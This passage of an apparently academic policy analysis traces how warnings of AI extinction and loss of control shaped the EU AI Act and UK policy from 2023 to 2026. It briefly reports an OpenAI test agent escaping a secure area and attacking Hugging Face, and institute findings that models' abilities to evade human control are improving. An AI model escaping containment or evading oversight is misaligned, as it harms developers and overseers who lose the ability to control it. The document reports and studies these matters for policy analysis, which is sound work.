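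The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, attributes this threshold to people who worried about human-level AI. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI had reported that language models improve predictably with more training data, computation and parameters (the model's adjustable values). Many AI safety researchers concluded that continued scaling could eventually produce human-level AI. If more computation makes models more capable, and more capable models are more dangerous, a regulator can use computation as a rough measure of danger.

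Boine writes that AI safety advocates suggested this measure and that Parliament adopted their reasoning. She cites no source for this, and her chronology is unreliable here. She has the three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission under way when ChatGPT appeared, although Parliament did not agree its position until June 2023. Another possible source is President Biden's order of October 2023, which used a threshold of the same kind, ten times higher. The safety community may have influenced both, but the threshold alone does not prove that European legislators accepted that community's views on extinction.

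Recital 110 contains stronger evidence. Recitals form the preamble to a law and help courts to interpret it, but they create no duties. This one mentions unintended problems in controlling models and aligning them with human intent, in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. It attributes the concern to "international approaches" and also refers to models that copy themselves or train other models. Legislators listed these dangers alongside weapons, cyber attacks, discrimination and disinformation. The largest disaster they described would affect an entire city, field of activity or community, and they did not mention human extinction.

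The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific, and its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, report on each model, and release it only if the risk stays within those limits. Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the Code, according to Uuk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Loss of control, which appeared in a non-binding recital of the Act, is now a risk that several of the leading developers have agreed to assess.

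### Did the EU's language change?

If the warnings of 2023 had changed how European politicians thought about AI, their language should have changed too. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined whom European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 presented as heroes and beneficiaries, and what the documents proposed. They found little change in these narratives, even after ChatGPT's release. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Germany, Parliament kept giving a favourable picture of the people and organisations involved, assumed that politicians could govern AI effectively, and called for coordinated regulation.

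Yet Parliament made large changes to the Act in the same years. Schmidt's three levels of ideas offer a way to reconcile these changes with the finding. Parliament adopted a new policy, duties for the makers of foundation models, within a programme that already treated AI as useful and governable. It did not need to accept a story about extinction to do so. The finding counts against the view that Parliament as a whole came to accept that story, but official documents are weak evidence of what a few negotiators said in private.

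*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of texts. It combines computer analysis of language with close reading to follow how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. The main themes were cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and risks that occur at scale, and extinction was not among them. Concern about scale fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, but people could arrive at it by thinking about cyber attacks or faulty software in millions of products rather than extinction.

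In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared three texts: the ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group published in 2019, the AI Act, and the Code of Practice. They coded each text for eight features, including the future it presents as desirable, the risks it identifies and the people it makes responsible. Like Oldenburg and Papyshev, they used the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries. They found "a gradual evolution rather than a rupture". The guidelines covered social and environmental well-being and wide participation in decisions, whereas the Code focuses on technical risk management by the companies themselves. All three present AI as a technology whose benefits Europe can secure by managing its dangers.

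Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU reproduces Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and strengthens the companies it regulates. Their comparison is better evidence of continuity than of corporate power, because readers cannot tell from a law's wording whose influence produced it. They also compared texts with different purposes, and a code for testing advanced models would be narrower than a statement of ethical principles whoever wrote it. Still, the continuity since 2019 makes it hard to treat the extinction statement as a turning point in EU thinking.

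### Product-safety law and the single market

A historical institutionalist can explain much of the Act without mentioning extinction. The Commission based its proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the single market. EU product law already classified goods by risk, placed duties on their sellers, and used technical standards to define what counts as safe. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final Act as a hybrid, in which most provisions still concern product safety, standardisation and consumer protection, and some protect fundamental rights.

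In a conference paper on five Commission documents from 2018 to 2020, af Malmborg argued that AI was a new policy field and therefore less bound by inherited paths ("path dependence"). He thought the Commission used grand narratives about the future to reduce uncertainty and help governments coordinate. But a new policy field does not require new legal methods. The Commission could be unsure about AI's future and still regulate it much as it regulates machinery.

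Existing law explains the Act's form better than it explains which dangers the Act covers. Boine points out that the Act's high-risk categories closely match the scandals of the preceding years. Amazon's recruitment software had penalised women, an American court algorithm had wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend, and the Dutch tax authority's system had falsely accused thousands of families of fraud. She argues that this way of thinking about AI, which she calls the "algorithmic accountability paradigm", produced most of the Act, and that legislators later added a layer that came from the AI safety community.

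She supports this by pointing to a gap between the layers. Companion chatbots may escape the strictest rules because they do not decide who gets jobs or benefits and their developers train them with far fewer than 10^25 operations. According to Boine, a 14-year-old boy took his own life after one such chatbot encouraged him to. A law built around two familiar stories would probably miss a danger that appears in neither. But legislators working from experience with earlier products might have missed it too, so the gap is consistent with both her explanation and one based on inherited law.

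The Act's rules for general-purpose models are the hardest to explain by path dependence. Based on product-safety law, one would expect the Act to regulate particular uses, as the Commission proposed and as France, Germany and Italy still wanted in November 2023. A test based on the computation used in training was new to EU product law. Historical institutionalists call the addition of new rules on top of old ones "layering", but the term does not explain why legislators added these particular rules. The Council's 2022 text suggests that the Act would have covered general-purpose AI in some form even without the existential-risk narrative. But without people who feared ever more powerful models, legislators would have had less reason to set a computation threshold or mention self-copying models. The evidence probably does not support crediting the narrative with more than this.

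### Negotiators and the public

The case broadly fits Schmidt's picture of the EU as a compound polity with strong coordinative and weak communicative discourse. The rules for general-purpose AI took shape in Council drafts, parliamentary committees and closed talks, and later among the participants who drafted the Code. Von der Leyen addressed the public only after the institutions had taken their positions, and the largest governments then argued for weaker rules. Oleart and Flores Moleón cite research that dismisses the EU's citizen panels on AI as "citizenwashing", a way to make policies look democratic. Outside the institutions, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described fears of existential risk as one of the narratives that powerful actors often amplify, and advised Europeans to debunk exaggerated claims about AI.

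Schmidt would look for an effect in the negotiators' agreement, but the concessions of December 2023 explain that agreement at least as well as persuasion does. The existential-risk narrative had more visible effects on details that specialists handled, such as the wording of a recital and the list of risks in the Code. Specialists could add loss of control to that list without convincing a head of government that humanity was in danger. Britain in 2023 was similar in this respect.

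### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package promised to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The AI part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which entered into force in late July.

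The main change is a delay to the rules for high-risk AI. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, so the scandal seems to have prompted a new rule within months.

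The official arguments for the Omnibus were mostly economic. The European Commission said it wanted to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. The Council also promised legal certainty and better conditions for innovation and growth, in a statement that appears in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. A practical reason was that European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that high-risk systems need. By October 2026 they had published only one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

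Critics disagree about how much the Omnibus changed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. Civil society groups and trade unions attacked the wider package as the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Oleart and Flores Moleón think the package accelerates the EU's existing course. In 2023, the Commission's president had quoted a warning about extinction, but they note that the Commission's 2025 plan for AI presented artificial general intelligence as a leap in capabilities that the next generation of models might bring closer.

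The existing structure survived this change of emphasis. European Union legislators again relied on Article 114 and kept the Act's division of systems by risk, as path dependence predicts. They also kept the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models. The rules closest to the extinction warnings therefore already apply, while much of the older product-safety layer does not yet. Readiness may explain this better than conviction, since the Commission already had a Code for general-purpose models but few of the standards for high-risk systems.

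## The UK from 2024 to 2026: policy after the Bletchley Park summit

The AI Safety Institute that Sunak announced at Bletchley Park had no statutory basis, so a later government could rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Parliament. The arguments that had produced it lost favour with ministers within about fifteen months. The institute survived under another name, and in 2026 it helped revive those arguments.

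### From catastrophic risk to growth

Three months after the summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had leaned too far towards a narrow view of AI safety. In their report on large language models, the peers called an existential catastrophe highly unlikely within a decade. They wanted more work on nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, and on the economic opportunities. Although they doubted the extinction warnings, they recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which went further than Sunak had.

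In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election in July, the Labour government repeated the aim in the King's Speech but listed no bill. Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak for declining to legislate, but he did not legislate as technology secretary.

In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme of data centres, public computing power and AI in public services. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the summit, wrote the plan. Because Clifford worked on both, the change in priorities is hard to explain as one group of experts displacing another. He also recommended continued support for the institute.

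On 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

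### What changed besides the name

In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa argues that the institute's function changed along with its name. She notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. She defines AI security as protection against outside threats and malicious actors, and says the institute now works only on this.

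| Subject | Plans in November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber attacks | Test whether models help criminals or hostile states | Testing continued, and Kyle added a team on criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | Test whether models can deceive their operators or copy themselves | The institute reported on models' ability to evade control, and later on AI that builds AI |
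| Bias, privacy and democracy | Study these alongside the frontier risks | Kyle excluded bias, and the institute adopted the language of "resilience" |
| Legal powers | None | None |

Her evidence is good on social harms but much weaker on loss of control. The AI Security Institute still describes its work as "AI safety and security research". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing that began in November 2023 and continued through the renaming. In a passage quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, the institute reported that some capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". In November 2026 it published *Technical primer*, which explains how AI systems might come to develop their successors with little or no human involvement. The institute would have had no reason to study this if it were concerned only with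 outside attackers.

Kyle mainly cut the institute's social agenda, which brought its scope closer to that of the Bletchley summit. Ministers stopped talking about extinction, but researchers kept studying the loss of control that might lead to it. Publications are an imperfect measure of how much effort went into each subject, and a breakdown of staff and spending would be better evidence.

### Does the climate study describe the institute?

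British climate policy also shows a gap between words and institutions. In *Legally robust, politically fragile?*, Asiamah, Jackson and colleagues (2026) applied Schmidt's framework to 127 political texts from the Conservative governments of 2010 to 2024, including manifestos, prime ministers' speeches, departmental strategies and parliamentary debates. The Climate Change Act 2008, with its binding limits on emissions and independent advisory committee, remained in force throughout, and Theresa May's government added a binding net zero target in 2019. But Conservative politicians, who had once presented climate policy as modernisation and global leadership, came to talk more about cost, energy security and national sovereignty.

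Asiamah and colleagues call this "discursive institutional dilution". An institution stays legally intact while the arguments for it become less coherent, less prominent or more contested. They identify four mechanisms, which can operate at the same time:

- Fragmentation, when politicians justify an institution in ways that compete, such as green leadership and cost control.
- Rhetorical neglect, when they seldom mention it.
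- Orphaning, when they set an ambitious target but never connect it to people's everyday concerns.
- Antagonistic reframing, when they describe it as unfair, burdensome or the project of an unaccountable elite.

The school climate strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests went against the trend, temporarily strengthening the case for climate action. Asiamah and colleagues conclude that climate institutions endure through meaning as well as law. Their case could support the simpler conclusion that a statute protects an institution from years of unfavourable talk. They also say that a diluted institution can still be effective, which leaves the eventual effect of dilution unclear.

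The AI Security Institute only partly fits the concept. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows fragmentation, since Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, justified the institute's work on several grounds: growth, better public services, trust and safety. He also praised the institute for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy. Although ministers neglected the extinction argument in 2025, they did not neglect the institute or attack it as a burden.

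Unlike in the climate case, there was also no statute to protect the institute, so if institutions depend on the arguments for them, it should have been the more fragile of the two. Instead, ministers gave it a new justification, probably in part because its staff were useful to governments with different priorities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Starmer. Historical institutionalists would expect such expertise to make an organisation hard to abandon.

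The institute's greater weakness was that support from British ministers could not guarantee it access to the models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A month later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to keep pre-release access. He said the institute was testing the newest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name an Anthropic model.

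### The extinction argument returns

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, took the extinction argument to members of Parliament. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians supported it. By late July 2026 the number had passed 125 (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the effort in Parliament, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models, and wanted serious investment in British ones.

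The campaign linked the risk of extinction to national security and technological independence. A politician could sign out of concern about any one of these, and backbenchers risk little by signing, so the signatures do not show how many lawmakers think extinction is likely.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. He kept Narayan as AI minister but promoted the post, so that Narayan now attended cabinet. Berger took this as a sign that Burnham had made AI a priority. That month, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

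On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then asked Burnham to back it and to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government did not support the bill. A backbench bill has little chance of becoming law without government support.

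The same month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. AJ Bell reported that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" when MPs questioned him about the dangers.

### The government's position in December 2026

By late November Burnham had gone much further, telling a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the institute, which thought capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them but was "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes him saying that it was not "all doom".

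An institution that grew out of the warnings of 2023 was now giving the prime minister its own warnings. This supports Bell's view that ideas and institutions shape one another over time. It also suggests how discourse can have a delayed effect. The specialists Sunak's government recruited could keep working on a danger while ministers talked about other things, then brief a later prime minister who was ready to listen.

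Burnham's response was largely diplomatic and administrative. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. The compact would commit them to human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The Budget had added £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

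Ministers have not introduced a bill on frontier AI. The nearest measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan said the government was considering how it could also protect against loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

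The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pressed for much more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models. They found ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or halt a release. They recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

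On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law. He argued against legally requiring independent testing before release, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

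### Legislators and voters

The existential risk argument that won over these lawmakers seems to do badly with the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily connect extinction to their own lives.

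The Social Change Lab, a British research group, reached a similar result in March 2026 with a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about one of several harms. On its index, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction had the lowest score, 14.

Some campaigners also cite a fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. The comparison must rely on an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or covered different countries, and this could account for part of the fall. The two message tests are firmer evidence, but both came before the incidents of July 2026.

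In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that extinction warnings did increase concern about catastrophe, without reducing concern about immediate harms. People can apparently accept that a danger is serious without acting on it.

Schmidt expects governments in a simple polity to win or lose their case with the public. These findings fit that expectation poorly, because campaigners persuaded lawmakers without first creating a popular movement. But most of those lawmakers were outside the small circle that makes decisions in Britain. They could ask questions, write letters and introduce a bill, but ministers could refuse them with little electoral risk. An argument that reaches Parliament but does not mobilise voters may put a subject on the agenda without determining the policy.

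The researchers also tested what would make people act, whereas Schmidt asks whether the public accepts a policy as necessary and right. The institute needs only public acceptance, but a law that imposed costs on powerful companies might need active support to survive their opposition.

### Other explanations

The change of government in 2024 explains little by itself, because Labour had promised more regulation than the Conservatives and then emphasised growth. The change of prime minister in 2026 probably matters more, since Burnham raised the rank of the AI minister soon after taking office. But he kept the same minister and has so far continued the government's refusal to regulate frontier models by law.

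Economic pressure explains the January 2025 plan well. A government that wanted investment had reason to stop emphasising catastrophic risks, whatever it believed about them. It had less reason to keep funding research on loss of control over AI, unless ministers also thought, as they often said, that testing would make businesses and the public more willing to use AI.

The AI incidents of 2026 best explain when ministers acted. Most of ControlAI's supporters had signed before OpenAI's agent escaped, so the escape cannot explain why they signed. The government's plans came after it and dealt with much the same problems. In October Narayan announced preparations to respond to agents that cause serious harm. Burnham spoke in November, days after an attack on the work and pensions ministry that he believed AI had assisted. This timing fits Kingdon's point that an idea needs a recognised problem.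 Without the earlier campaign and the institute's research, ministers might have treated the same incidents as ordinary cyber security failures.

American policy probably influenced Britain strongly in 2025. Rachovitsa sees the Paris refusal and the renaming as alignment with Washington, and both came weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, which supports her view. But Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States renamed its own. It also followed Washington's language more closely than its conduct, and kept leading joint tests with other countries' institutes after the Americans had stopped taking part.

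Dependence on American companies is also the simplest explanation for the lack of a law, though ministers have given other reasons. In 2023 they called legislation premature because the technology was not yet well enough understood. By December 2026 the government had three years of test results and a prime minister who spoke of a tipping point, and Reynolds objected that Britain would lose access if it passed a law. Ministers kept to the same decision while their arguments changed, which suggests that those arguments were not the reason for it. Reynolds's objection would lose its force if the United States made testing before release compulsory. If Britain still refused to legislate, that would be evidence that access had not been the main concern.
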